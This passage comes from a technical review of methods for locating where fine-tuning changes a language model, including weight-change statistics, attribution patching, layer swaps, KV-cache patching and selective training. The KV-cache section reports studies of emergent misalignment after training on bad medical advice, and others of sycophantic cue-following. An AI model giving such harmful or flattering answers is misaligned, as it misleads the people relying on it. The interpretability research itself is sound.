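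A model with lower average training loss can even perform worse. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, fine-tuned models on correct solutions to the same mathematics problems, written by either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b. Training loss fell to 0.2–0.3 on the DeepSeek solutions but only to about 0.6 on the gpt-oss solutions. Yet Llama3.1-8B averaged 29.5% on five mathematics benchmarks after training on the DeepSeek solutions and 50.5% after training on the gpt-oss ones. Training for longer did not close the gap in the two models tested.

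The two losses come from different texts, so the lower loss does not mean the model learned more. The DeepSeek solutions contained more tokens that were easy to predict. After training, about 75% of their tokens had a loss below 0.1, while words that marked a turn in the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" and "Another", remained much harder to predict.

A researcher can make the allocation more specific by measuring the loss only on examples or tokens that express the behaviour. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) extends Loss Change Allocation in this way with POLCA, a method that splits the loss change by training example and by direction of movement in weight space. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. POLCA also identified the skill of carrying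 a digit, which was not visible in those curves.

More specific data do not solve the problem of interactions between layers. In the earlier example, block 8 marks certain requests and block 24 triggers a refusal when the mark is present. If block 8 changes first, the loss on refusals falls only when block 24 changes, so the allocation attributes the whole decrease to block 24. Yet undoing the change in block 8 would still remove the refusals. If block 24 had changed first, the allocation would have attributed the decrease to block 8, even if the final weights were identical.

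### Weight change and accuracy across 1,070 training runs

Another approach is to train many models and check whether those that changed more in a given layer also improved more. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi et al., 2025) did this with 12 base models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The ten training datasets were in English and covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. The main runs used 1,000 examples from each dataset, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Further runs varied the amount and mixture of data. Of the 1,070 runs, 1,059 finished. The main results cover only ten of the models because there were problems evaluating the other two.

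The researchers tested the models on 12 benchmarks. At each relative depth, they calculated the Pearson correlation across runs between how much the weights changed and the overall gain in accuracy. The weights changed more towards the output, as Zhao and colleagues also found in OLMo2-13B, where the change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. But the correlation with accuracy gain was highest about 60% of the way through the network and lower in the early and late layers.

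The weight changes of different models were most alike at around the same depth, in the middle layers. From about 60% depth onwards, the activations also varied in more independent directions than in the base models. Harada and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the middle layers are important to the benefits of fine-tuning.

The result counts against simply measuring a layer's importance by the size of its change. It is weaker evidence that the improvement is located in the middle layers, because a correlation measures how two quantities vary together, regardless of how large they are. Suppose three runs improve accuracy by 2, 4 and 6 points. If a middle layer changes by 1, 2 and 3 units, its correlation with accuracy is 1. If the last layer changes by 10, 11 and 10 units, its correlation is 0. The last layer's change could still be necessary for all three improvements, for example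 if it teaches the model to answer in the format that the benchmarks require.

The choice of dataset could also affect both how much the middle layers change and how much benchmark scores improve. Alpaca and UltraChat, two general instruction datasets, improved most benchmark scores, while FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, reduced most of them. If the general datasets also changed the middle layers more, the correlation would appear even if those changes did not cause the improvement. Runs that share a dataset or base model are also not independent, so a thousand runs provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated experiments would.

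The training method may also influence the correlation. The LoRA runs used a fifth of the learning rate of full fine-tuning and batches four times as large, so if the correlation combines both kinds of run, it could partly reflect differences between the methods. Calculating it separately for each method, and comparing runs that differ only in their random seed, would remove some of these influences.

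The overall accuracy gain also averages over benchmarks for mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and following instructions, and the same dataset can help with one and harm another. A peak in the average could therefore hide a later peak for formatting and an earlier one for knowledge. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gives some causal support for the middle layers in one case. After reinforcement learning on code, swapping layers showed that the middle half accounted for the change in behaviour, even though the weights had changed almost uniformly across layers.

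### How edge attribution estimates importance

Li, Sen and colleagues found that activations changed most in about the last tenth of the layers. They also estimated which parts of their fine-tuned models mattered for each task, using edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. An edge is a connection from one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can change what one component sends to another without changing anything else the second component receives.

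Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every edge, and a model can have a very large number of them. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks some key information. If an edge carries the activation $e$ on the normal prompt and $e'$ on the corrupted one, and $M$ is a score for the model's output, then the effect of patching the edge is approximately

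$$\Delta M \approx (e'-e)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial e}.$$

Suppose an edge carries a single number, 2 on the normal prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the derivative of the score with respect to that number is 0.4. The estimated effect is $(0.5 - 2) \times 0.4 = -0.6$.

This score uses the gradient with respect to an activation, not a weight. It estimates how the output would change if a component received the signal from the corrupted prompt. An edge with a large gradient still scores zero if its activation is the same on both prompts.

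The output score also differs from the training loss. Li and colleagues used the difference between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. Unlike the loss, this difference still has a useful gradient when the model is already confident and correct.

Weight gradients and the gradients used for attribution scores are not fully independent, because both are backpropagated through the same later layers. If the backward signal grows or shrinks with depth, it can affect both weight gradients and attribution scores. Agreement between them would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between weight gradients and the results of real interventions.

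### Attribution scores and change in four models

The four models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, and each of the three tasks had two datasets. Li and colleagues made the corrupted prompts by masking the words that expressed sentiment, the answer within a passage, or the whole English sentence that the model had to translate. They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and added up the scores in each layer. These edges alone preserved at least 90% of task performance.

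They compared these totals with how much each layer's attention patterns changed, measured as the average KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models' patterns. The layers whose attention changed most did not necessarily have the highest attribution scores, and the paper concludes that the size of an internal change is only weakly related to causal importance.

The attribution scores were also more concentrated than the attention changes. The researchers measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 if every layer has an equal share and 0 if one layer has everything. The entropy of the attribution scores was 0.40–0.74, which in 12-layer GPT-2 Small would correspond to an even spread over about three to six layers.

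The evidence for a weak relationship comes mainly from plots of the two profiles and from these entropies. But two profiles can have different entropies and still be similar. If attention changes by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units in four layers, and the attribution scores are 0, 0, 0 and 10, the normalised entropies are 0.92 and 0, yet both profiles peak in the fourth layer and their correlation is 0.77. A rank correlation for each model and dataset would test the claim more directly.

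Attribution scores can also be inaccurate. When Syed and colleagues compared them with activation patching on a task about completing Python documentation, the relationship was fairly weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the linear approximation exaggerated some large effects. The scores were still generally good at identifying connections that earlier researchers had found by hand, so they may be more reliable for choosing connections than for measuring the effect of each one.

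Li and colleagues therefore checked their selected edges with real activation patching. They replaced the activations on all 400 edges with those from the corrupted prompt, then did the same with 400 random edges, averaging the results over 20 random selections. The table shows how much performance fell in each case.

| Model | Sentiment (Yelp) | Question answering (SQuAD) | Translation (KDE4) |
|---|---|---|---|
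| GPT-2 Small | 85% vs 61% | 80% vs 55% | 80% vs 67% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 83% vs 59% | 82% vs 55% | 84% vs 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81% vs 61% | 86% vs 52% | 82% vs 44% |
| Llama-2-7B | 81% vs 58% | 84% vs 52% | 79% vs 54% |

Patching the selected edges removed more performance than patching random edges in every case, so the method selected edges better than chance. In most cases, though, patching random edges also removed about half of the performance or more. The check is evidence that the selected edges matter as a group, but it does not show that the total for each layer is accurate.

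A more basic limit is that attribution scores identify the components a fine-tuned model uses for a task, including ones that the base model already used and fine-tuning barely changed. A component that processes the words of a film review may be essential for classifying its sentiment even if its weights did not change. The mismatch between change and importance could therefore exist partly because the base model already did much of the necessary computation. To find what fine-tuning added, a researcher would need to compare attribution scores in the base and fine-tuned models, or undo the weight changes.

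Li and colleagues did intervene on the weight changes in another experiment. Fine-tuning on one task often damaged performance on an unrelated one, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more high-scoring edges. The researchers froze the components that both tasks used and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. Performance on the second task was better than after ordinary full fine-tuning in all nine cases, by between 2% and 84%.

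This suggests that changes to the shared components caused some of the damage. The comparison would be stronger with a control that froze an equal number of other components, because freezing any large part of a model could help preserve its existing abilities.

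## Locating a behaviour by swapping weights and activations

Weight changes and attribution scores can suggest where a model learned a behaviour, but a layer swap tests this directly. Layer swaps and activation patching can identify different parts of the same model, because a change to one layer's weights may affect behaviour only by changing the activations of later layers.

### How to run a layer swap

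A full test has six steps:

1. Choose a score for the behaviour on which the two models clearly differ.
2. Put the fine-tuned weights of the suspected layers into the base model, to test whether they are enough.
3. Put the base weights of those layers into the fine-tuned model, to test whether the changes are needed.
4. Repeat both swaps with random sets of layers of the same size.
5. Check that the hybrid models still perform normally on other tasks.
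6. Swap combinations of layers, because their effects may not add.

A good score detects partial effects as well as complete ones. *Many Biases, One Circuit* studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. One score counts how often the model switches to the cued option, and another measures how much the cue raises that option's probability. Suppose a cue raises the probability from 10% to 60% in the fine-tuned model and from 10% to 40% in a hybrid. The hybrid may never switch its answer, but the second score shows that it keeps 60% of the cue's effect (30 of 50 percentage points).

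The difference between the two models must also be much larger than the measurement error. If one refuses 40% of requests and the other 50%, an error of five points in a hybrid's refusal rate is half the difference. When Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers in OLMo 2, scores on a general knowledge test changed by only 0.001–0.003, which is too little to compare layers reliably.

Let $B$ be the base model's score, $F$ the fine-tuned model's score, and $s(S)$ the score of a hybrid with fine-tuned weights only in the layers $S$. If $\bar S$ stands for all the other layers, the results of the two swaps are

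$$E(S) = \frac{s(S)-B}{F-B}, \qquad N(S) = \frac{F-s(\bar S)}{F-B} = 1 - E(\bar S).$$

$E$ is the share of the behaviour that the changes in $S$ produce alone, and $N$ is the share that disappears without them. Suppose the base model refuses 10% of requests and the fine-tuned model refuses 90%. If putting the fine-tuned weights for layers 8–15 into the base model raises its refusal rate to 70%, then $E = 0.75$. If putting the base weights for those layers into the fine-tuned model only lowers its rate to 80%, then $N = 0.125$. The changes in layers 8–15 can produce most of the behaviour alone, but removing them has little effect because the changes in other layers can also produce most of it.

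A hybrid can match the fine-tuned model's average score while behaving differently on individual examples. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) therefore reports two results for its swaps. One compares how many cue-induced errors the hybrid and the fine-tuned model correct, and the other measures how much those corrections overlap. If each model corrects 50 of 100 errors but only 25 are the same, the first result is 100% and the second is 50%.

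The swap must also include every kind of weight that training changed. The same study swapped only attention matrices, so it could not test a training method that had also changed the feed-forward and output matrices. The swap also needs a fixed rule for handling the embeddings, the final normalisation and the output matrix, because they are not part of any block.

A simple check is to build a hybrid with all the blocks from one model and the remaining parts from the other. The hybrid should score almost the same as the model that supplied the blocks. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports that this held in 15 of 16 comparisons where every block came from a single model. If the check fails, the parts outside the blocks account for some of the behaviour, or the code contains an error.

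### Random controls and general ability

If the suspected layers had no special role, they would still have a larger effect than all 20 random control sets about 5% of the time (1 in 21).

The random sets should also be arranged like the suspected layers, because a block of six neighbouring layers meets the other model's layers at only two places, while six scattered layers can meet them at twelve. To test whether the layers that changed most matter most, some controls should also have weight changes as large as those in the suspected layers.

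Controls can fail because they include relevant layers by accident. *Many Biases, One Circuit* required in advance that six middle layers have more than twice the effect of the strongest control. The middle layers of the Tulu model failed this test. Some random control sets included layer 17, which contains an attention head with a large effect on cued answers, and these sets moved behaviour by 0.63–0.74 of the difference between the two checkpoints.

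The control scores below 0.3 reported earlier came from a second group of random sets, which the researchers chose so that none included this layer. These scores are good evidence that swaps in most other layers do little. But the first result still shows that a swap outside the middle layers can also move the behaviour.

A broken model can appear to lose almost any behaviour, so swapping experiments also need to check general ability. A hybrid that produces nonsense will not refuse harmful requests, but this doesn't mean that the swapped layers had learned to refuse. Laubrock measured each hybrid's perplexity on 40 ordinary texts and found no breakdown in fluency. A model can write fluently and still lose a specific ability, so it also helps to test a task that resembles the behaviour but that fine-tuning did not change.

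### Effects that do not add

For two sets of layers $A$ and $B$, the interaction is

$$I(A,B) = E(A\cup B) - E(A) - E(B).$$

The interaction between the two sets is 0 if their effects add, −1 if each set alone produces the whole behaviour, and +1 if the behaviour requires both. If a researcher only added each set to the base model separately and summed the effects, sets that had each learned the whole behaviour would seem to have twice their actual combined effect, and sets that only work together would seem to have none.

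A 32-layer model has more than four billion possible sets of layers to swap. Grouping the layers into four blocks leaves only 16 combinations, including the two original models. A researcher can then subdivide the block that affects the behaviour most.

Zhou measured the interaction between the earlier and later layers of instruction-tuned models. The shift reported earlier was 2.44 with the instruction-tuned model's own activations and 0.76 with the base model's. The interaction is the difference between these shifts, 1.68, before dividing by the total difference. It was almost the same (1.70) when Zhou used the base model's final normalisation and output matrix in every hybrid instead of the instruction-tuned model's.

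A controlled experiment showed that the interaction depends on more than what the model learns to write. Zhou trained two LoRA versions of each base model to give identical answers in one of four formats, including JSON and reversed text. One version was trained on prompts that requested the format in ordinary language, and the other on prompts that used an arbitrary code the model had to learn.

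The code version had a higher interaction in all three pairs of runs on each model, by an average of 5.56 on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B. This is probably because the earlier layers had to learn what the code meant before the later layers could apply the format. The total size of the weight change did not reflect this difference. On Qwen3-4B, its norm was between 9.19 and 9.71 in every run.

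### Even weight changes with uneven effects

*Correctness vs Efficiency* most clearly compares the size of weight changes with their effects. It used reinforcement learning to train a 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems. One run rewarded programs that passed tests with small inputs, while another rewarded only programs that passed every test. Slow programs can pass small tests, so the first model wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, while the second wrote more that gave wrong answers. Both solved about the same share of difficult problems.

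The researchers compared these two models with each other, not with a base model. If the squared difference between their weights were spread evenly, each layer would account for 1.56% of it. Layers 2–63 were all close to this figure, with layers 24–36 slightly above it and layers 0 and 1 well below. Within each matrix, the difference was also spread over many directions, and the ten strongest accounted for only 10–19% of its squared size.

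The swaps gave a much less even result:

| Layers swapped | Share of all layers | Share of the behavioural difference moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 25% | Almost none |
| 48–63 | 25% | Almost none |
| 24–31 | 12.5% | About half |
| 16–47 | 50% | All, or slightly more |

Swapping the middle layers (16–47) worked in both directions, so the differences in those layers were both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Layers 24–31 had about four times the effect that their share of the weight difference would suggest. Some of these layers differed slightly more than average, but not by enough to explain such a large effect. The last 16 layers, which were nearest the loss, had almost no effect on this behaviour.

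The hybrids also worked normally. They solved 32.8–37.4% of the difficult problems, and their errors followed the same trade-off between slow programs and wrong answers. Averaging the two models' weights in different proportions moved the behaviour smoothly from one model's to the other's, another sign that their layers were compatible. The study did not use random sets of layers, but the outer layers served a similar purpose.

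The main limitation is that both models had already gone through reinforcement learning from the same starting point, so the swaps locate what made one run differ from the other. Anything that both runs learned in the same way, perhaps in other layers, would not appear in the comparison.

### Activations that carry a change from elsewhere

*Many Biases, One Circuit* swapped activations rather than weights to locate a difference between checkpoints. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the final stage of reinforcement learning made cues more effective. The paper swapped attention patterns, as described earlier, between the checkpoints from before and after this stage. Swapping them in layers 10–15 of Tulu and 12–17 of OLMo moved the effect of suggested answers by 0.61–0.73 of the difference between the checkpoints. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct.

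This does not show that reinforcement learning changed the relevant weights in those six layers, because weight changes in earlier layers could also alter the six layers' attention patterns. Exchanging only the queries, the vectors used to find relevant earlier tokens, moved 0.54–0.57 of the difference in OLMo. Each layer computes its queries from the stream and its own weights, so this result does not identify the responsible weights either.

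Another experiment in the same paper shows that the mechanism for a behaviour can be far from the learned change. The researchers selected eight attention heads in each of three aligned models and reset the heads' outputs to their values without the cue. This reversed 69–92% of the answer changes that cues had caused, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads, so the selected heads were clearly important to the behaviour.

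Yet copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into an aligned model barely changed how often it followed cues. Both versions of the heads supported the behaviour, so these weights did not cause the difference between the two models. The test did not cover all the heads' weights in every model. To check that copying weights could have an effect, the researchers copied the early layers of a fine-tuned model into its base model, and cue-following increased.

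Activation patching alone would have suggested that alignment training had put the behaviour in these heads.

### Testing the weights of single heads and neurons

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the weight swap to much smaller parts of a model. They took a version of a base model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and copied the weights of one attention head or one feed-forward neuron from it into the base model. The prompt stayed the same, so any change in the activations came from the new weights.

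Instead of grading the model's text, they measured an internal signal. They averaged the difference in the fine-tuned model's residual stream between prompts with and without an instruction, which gave a direction associated with following it. At one chosen layer, called the anchor, they then measured how closely a model's stream matched this direction. If $a$ is that similarity and $M_c$ is the base model with fine-tuned weights in component $c$, the score is the average over prompts of

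$$E_w(c) = \frac{a(M_c) - a(M_{\text{base}})}{a(M_{\text{fine-tuned}}) - a(M_{\text{base}})} .$$

Testing every neuron separately would take too much computing time, so Sun and colleagues used a first-order estimate to select candidates:

$$a(M_c) - a(M_{\text{base}}) \approx \sum_{p\in c}\Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta_p} .$$

Here $\Delta\theta_p$ is the amount by which fine-tuning changed weight $p$. Suppose fine-tuning changed a component's two weights by 0.02 and −0.01, and the corresponding derivatives are 5 and 2. The estimated effect is $0.10 - 0.02 = 0.08$. If the full difference in similarity between the models is 0.4, the component restores about 20% of that difference.

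The gradient in this formula is not the gradient of the training loss. The formula multiplies each weight's derivative by how much the weight changed, so a weight has no estimated effect if either is zero, however large the other is.

Weight Patching identified components in shallow layers as likely sources of the learned instruction signal. Activation patching pointed to middle-layer attention heads that gathered the signal and passed it on, and to later components that turned it into text. A middle-layer head can therefore be important for passing on a signal that earlier weights produced.

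However, the measurement cannot fairly compare early and late weights. Changing a layer after the anchor cannot affect the stream at the anchor, so every later component scores exactly zero. The shallow result is therefore informative only about layers up to the anchor. The test also moves one component at a time, so it can miss changes that work only together. Sun and colleagues found some further support when they used the scores to decide how to merge several fine-tuned models, which gave the best average performance of the methods they compared.

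### Behaviours that travel in cached activations

At every layer, attention computes a key and a value from each token's vector. The keys help determine which earlier tokens a later token draws on, and the values carry the information it receives. Software normally stores the keys and values in a key–value (KV) cache to avoid recalculating them for each new token.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, used the cache to separate reading a prompt from writing an answer. They trained LoRA versions of three models on 12 tasks, then swapped caches between each fine-tuned version and the original. When the original model received the fine-tuned model's cache, it wrote the answer with its own unchanged weights, so any new behaviour must have come from the activations in the cache.

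One of the behaviours was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original model never did. When the original model used the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt and the answer so far, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, about two thirds of the full effect.

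In the opposite direction, giving the fine-tuned model the original's cache mostly removed the misalignment. The results for the other behaviours fell into a few groups:

| Behaviour learned | Fine-tuned cache enough for the original model? | Fine-tuned model needs its own cache? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, refusing, writing in lower case | Largely | Largely |
| Emergent misalignment, sycophancy | Largely | Largely |
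| Step-by-step reasoning, in the Qwen models | Yes | Yes |
| Step-by-step reasoning, in Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | No |
| Extracting data, parsing sentences, converting spelling to pronunciation | Mostly not | Mostly not |

A plausible explanation is that the original models could already write in German or give harmful advice, and the cached activations triggered these abilities. Converting Georgian spelling to pronunciation may require new computation for every word of the answer, which the original weights can't perform.

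The important activations were concentrated at a few positions. Loos and Eberle replaced the cache one token at a time and found that the predicted words changed suddenly when they replaced tokens in parts of the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) and in the markers that separate the user's message from the answer. For misalignment, the last token of the prompt had a particularly large effect. These tokens were identical in every training example, so training could have attached the behaviour to them.

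The cache contains keys and values from all layers, so the experiment does not locate the behaviour at any depth. It also does not show that the behaviour is independent of the weights, because the fine-tuned weights produced the cached activations. Swapping the cache at only some layers would show which layers' keys and values carry the behaviour, and weight swaps could then identify where the change begins.

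Models trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning relied less on their own caches for conventions such as answering in German, so either the cache or the new weights could be enough to produce them. When the models trained to parse sentences received the original model's cache throughout the answer, 17–41% of their responses became incoherent loops, so part of their apparent loss of ability came from the swap disrupting the model.

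### Early weights and later activations in the same model

Laubrock applied both kinds of test to the same change. Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, and used a score, $d'$, to measure how well their answers separated the two groups. A $d'$ of 0 is chance, and a negative $d'$ means the model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. Simple classifiers could tell the two groups apart from the models' activations, but the models' answers made little use of this information. Across six model families, post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average.

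In the 32-layer model Apertus, supervised fine-tuning reduced $d'$ from 0.43 to −0.04 on summaries of textbook chapters. A hybrid with the first eight layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, while the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. Changes in the first eight layers were therefore enough to remove the base model's ability, and the decline did not occur without them.

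Activation patching at layer 16 located the difference in the activations at the question that followed the summary. Exchanging these activations transferred all of the difference, while exchanging those at the words of the summary had no effect on it. Early weights had changed how the model used the text to answer the question, and by the middle of the network the effect was in the question's activations.

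The study also tested negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Classifiers could perfectly predict whether these statements were true from the models' activations, before and after fine-tuning. But Apertus ranked them the wrong way round before supervised fine-tuning ($d' = -0.88$) and almost perfectly afterwards. In OLMo 2, $d'$ rose from 0.80 to 3.36. For these statements, swaps located the responsible weight changes mainly in layers 9–16.

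To locate the improvement in OLMo 2, Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model at one layer and one part of the prompt at a time. The table shows how much of the improvement each patch transferred.

| Layer | Activations at the statement | Activations after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

At layer 12, most of the improvement was in the statement's activations. By layer 16, attention had moved it to the tokens after the statement, and from layer 20 on, the statement's activations had no effect. A researcher who patched only layer 20 would find the improvement in the last part of the prompt and miss that it began in the statement. The two effects at layer 12 add up to 119%, so they overlap.

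Apertus reached a similar result, but its activations on the statement never transferred more than 23% of the improvement, while those after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10. Two models can therefore learn the same behaviour in similar layers but carry it at different positions in the prompt.

### Hybrids that behave like neither parent

The shares $E$ and $N$ are easiest to interpret when a hybrid's score lies between the scores of the two models it combines. The scores of Laubrock's hybrids often fell outside that range. The Apertus hybrid that scored −0.50 did much worse than the fine-tuned model, which scored −0.04, even though three quarters of the hybrid's layers came from the better-scoring base model. Putting only the first fine-tuned layer into the base model raised the score to 0.73, higher than that of either original model.

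On the textbook summaries, six of 18 Apertus hybrids and four of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids were reliably outside their parents' range. Laubrock repeated the swaps with statements about general facts, which both parents judged about equally well. With these statements, none of the 14 Apertus hybrids and one of the 14 OLMo 2 hybrids fell outside the range.

Swapping therefore did not damage the models in general. But the parents were close to chance at judging the summaries, where small disturbances can easily reorder scores. Laubrock notes that a better control would be another near-chance judgement that fine-tuning had not changed.

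A share above 1 or below 0 suggests that the swapped layers do not fit their new neighbours. For example, if $B = 0.43$, $F = -0.04$ and the hybrid scores −0.50, then $E = 1.98$. Here the changes produced something new, and it would be misleading to call it twice the learned behaviour. A report should therefore give the original scores as well as the shares.

The mismatch can be much worse during unstable training. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on Chinese dialects. In some runs, accuracy collapsed within the first few updates and then recovered. They combined lower layers from the original model with upper layers from these early checkpoints, and also did the reverse, varying the layer where the two models were joined.

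The depth at which the layers were least compatible varied between models and from one checkpoint to the next. By step 10, when recognition was recovering, the mismatch was generally smaller. Swapping at a single early checkpoint may therefore locate a temporary disruption rather than the behaviour that remains at the end of training.

### Changes that are spread out or depend on other layers

Some behaviours may be spread across many layers rather than located in a few. If all 32 layers of a model contributed equally and independently, swapping any six would move the behaviour by about 19%. Under the threshold of 0.3 used in the biased-answer study, every such set would count as having no effect, even though every layer contributed.

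If a behaviour depended on changes spread across many layers, the score would rise steadily as the boundary between the two models moved through the network one layer at a time. A change confined to a few layers would produce a sharp step instead. In OLMo 2, the effect on authorship judgements built up gradually over layers 1–14.

The two directions of a swap can also give different results. Laubrock found this with short chat messages, where fine-tuning lowered Apertus's score from −0.23 to −0.73. Restoring the first eight base layers brought the fine-tuned model back to −0.27, so nearly all of the decline depended on the changes in those layers. But putting the first eight fine-tuned layers into the base model lowered its score only to −0.31. Using 16 fine-tuned layers lowered it to −0.70, almost the full decline.

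A middle layer's effect may also depend on later layers that fine-tuning did not change. In the earlier example, layer 8 learns to mark certain requests, and the unchanged layer 24 turns the mark into a refusal. A layer swap would identify only layer 8, but disabling layer 24 would also remove the refusals.

OLMo 2's improvement on negated statements is a real example of this kind of dependence. When the base model received the fine-tuned model's statement activations at layer 12, its own later layers turned them into mostly correct answers, so 82% of the improvement required no change to those layers.

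A swap shows what a layer's changed weights can do in combination with the layers around them. The same weights might have no effect in another model whose later layers respond differently. To identify the rest of the mechanism, a researcher can keep the successful swap in place and disable or patch the later layers one at a time. If disabling or patching a layer removes the behaviour, that layer is part of how the model produces it, even if fine-tuning never changed its weights.

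## Testing a location by training only some layers

Layer swaps test what the changed weights do in a model that has already been fine-tuned. A researcher can instead choose some layers before training, freeze the rest, and measure how well the model learns the task by changing only those layers. This shows where a model can learn a behaviour, but not where it would learn it in ordinary fine-tuning, when every layer can change.

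### What selective training measures

Let $S$ be the layers chosen for training and $\bar S$ the frozen ones. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, define the procedure as finding

$$\min_{\theta_S}\; \mathcal{L}\left(\theta_S,\ \theta_{\bar S}^{\text{base}}\right).$$

When only $S$ is trained, its weights can adapt to a model whose other layers stay fixed. A layer swap instead inserts the weights that $S$ learned while all the other layers were also training.

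Suppose a model's output is $a + b$, both weights start at 0, and the correct output is 2. In ordinary training, the two weights receive the same gradient, so each ends at 1. If only $a$ can change, it rises to 2 and the model learns the task perfectly. But copying $a$ from the ordinary run into the base model gives an output of only 1, because the other half of the change is in $b$.

A fair comparison also needs equal numbers of trainable weights. A LoRA update of rank $r$ to a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns has $r(d+k)$ trainable weights, so rank 32 in 8 layers has the same number as rank 8 in 32 layers of the same size. Even then, the best learning rate may differ between the two. LoRA software usually multiplies the update by $\alpha/r$, where $\alpha$ is set by the developer, so raising the rank without adjusting $\alpha$ also makes the update smaller.

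### Surgical fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues worked mainly with image classifiers. They fine-tuned each network on a small set of images that differed from its original training data, training only one block in each run. The best block to train depended on how the new data differed. Training the first block worked best for blurred or otherwise corrupted images, a middle block for familiar classes with unfamiliar members (such as new kinds of vegetable), and the last layer for changed labels.

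There is a simple reason to expect this. If a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix $A$, changing the first layer's weights from $B$ to $BA^{-1}$ undoes it, and no later layer needs to change. If the correct outputs double instead, doubling the last layer's weights is enough.

The same dependence appeared in a vision transformer. On medical images from new hospitals, training only the embedding layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for training all layers. On satellite images from new regions, training only the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for training all layers.

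Lee and colleagues tested the method on networks where they knew which part was damaged. They added noise to the weights of one part of a trained classifier, then tried to repair the network by training each part separately. The table shows the accuracy after training.

| Part trained | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
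| Block 2 | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Block 3 | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Everything | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

When noise was added to any one of the three blocks, training that block gave the best result. But when the last layer was damaged, training block 3 repaired the network as well as training the last layer did. A researcher could not have told from the scores alone whether block 3 or the last layer had changed.

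Lee and colleagues also tried to choose layers automatically from their gradients. Their rule, Auto-RGN, divides each layer's gradient norm by its weight norm, rescales these ratios to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies each layer's learning rate by the result. It repeats this after every pass through the data. On all seven image datasets, Auto-RGN matched or beat ordinary training of the whole network. In the noise experiment, it gave the damaged block the highest learning rates.

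This is good evidence that relative gradient size can identify a layer that needs to change. The implications are less clear for a language model learning a new behaviour, where no single layer is damaged. Trying every block and keeping the one that did best on separate validation data also beat Auto-RGN on six of the seven datasets, with the largest gap on reversed labels (93.8% versus 87.7%).

Training only the first block on corrupted images helped less with more training images, probably because freezing layers mainly prevents a network from overfitting a small dataset.

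### The OLMo 2 and Mistral study

Zhao and colleagues measured how much each layer changed and also trained only selected layers, using OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and Mistral-7B. The later layers changed most by every measure. In the 13-billion-parameter model, weight change roughly doubled towards the output. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the CKA similarity between base and fine-tuned activations stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average activation vector moved by less than 1 in most layers and by more than 12 near the output.

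The selective-training results do not fit well with the paper's explanation, which is nearly the same as the popular argument. The paper suggests that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it travels back through the layers, so the model encodes new knowledge mainly in the late layers.

Zhao and colleagues divided each OLMo 2 model into five equal groups of layers, placed LoRA matrices in some of the groups, and tested the models on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

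| Model | Layers trained | Score | Score with all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Last fifth | 0.135 | 0.19 |
| 7B | Second fifth from the input | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| 13B | First fifth | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 13B | Middle three fifths | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 32B | First fifth | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 32B | Second and third fifths | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The paper calls the successful group in the 7B model "upper-middle", but it numbers the groups from the input, so this group lies between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. The layers whose weights changed most are much closer to the output.

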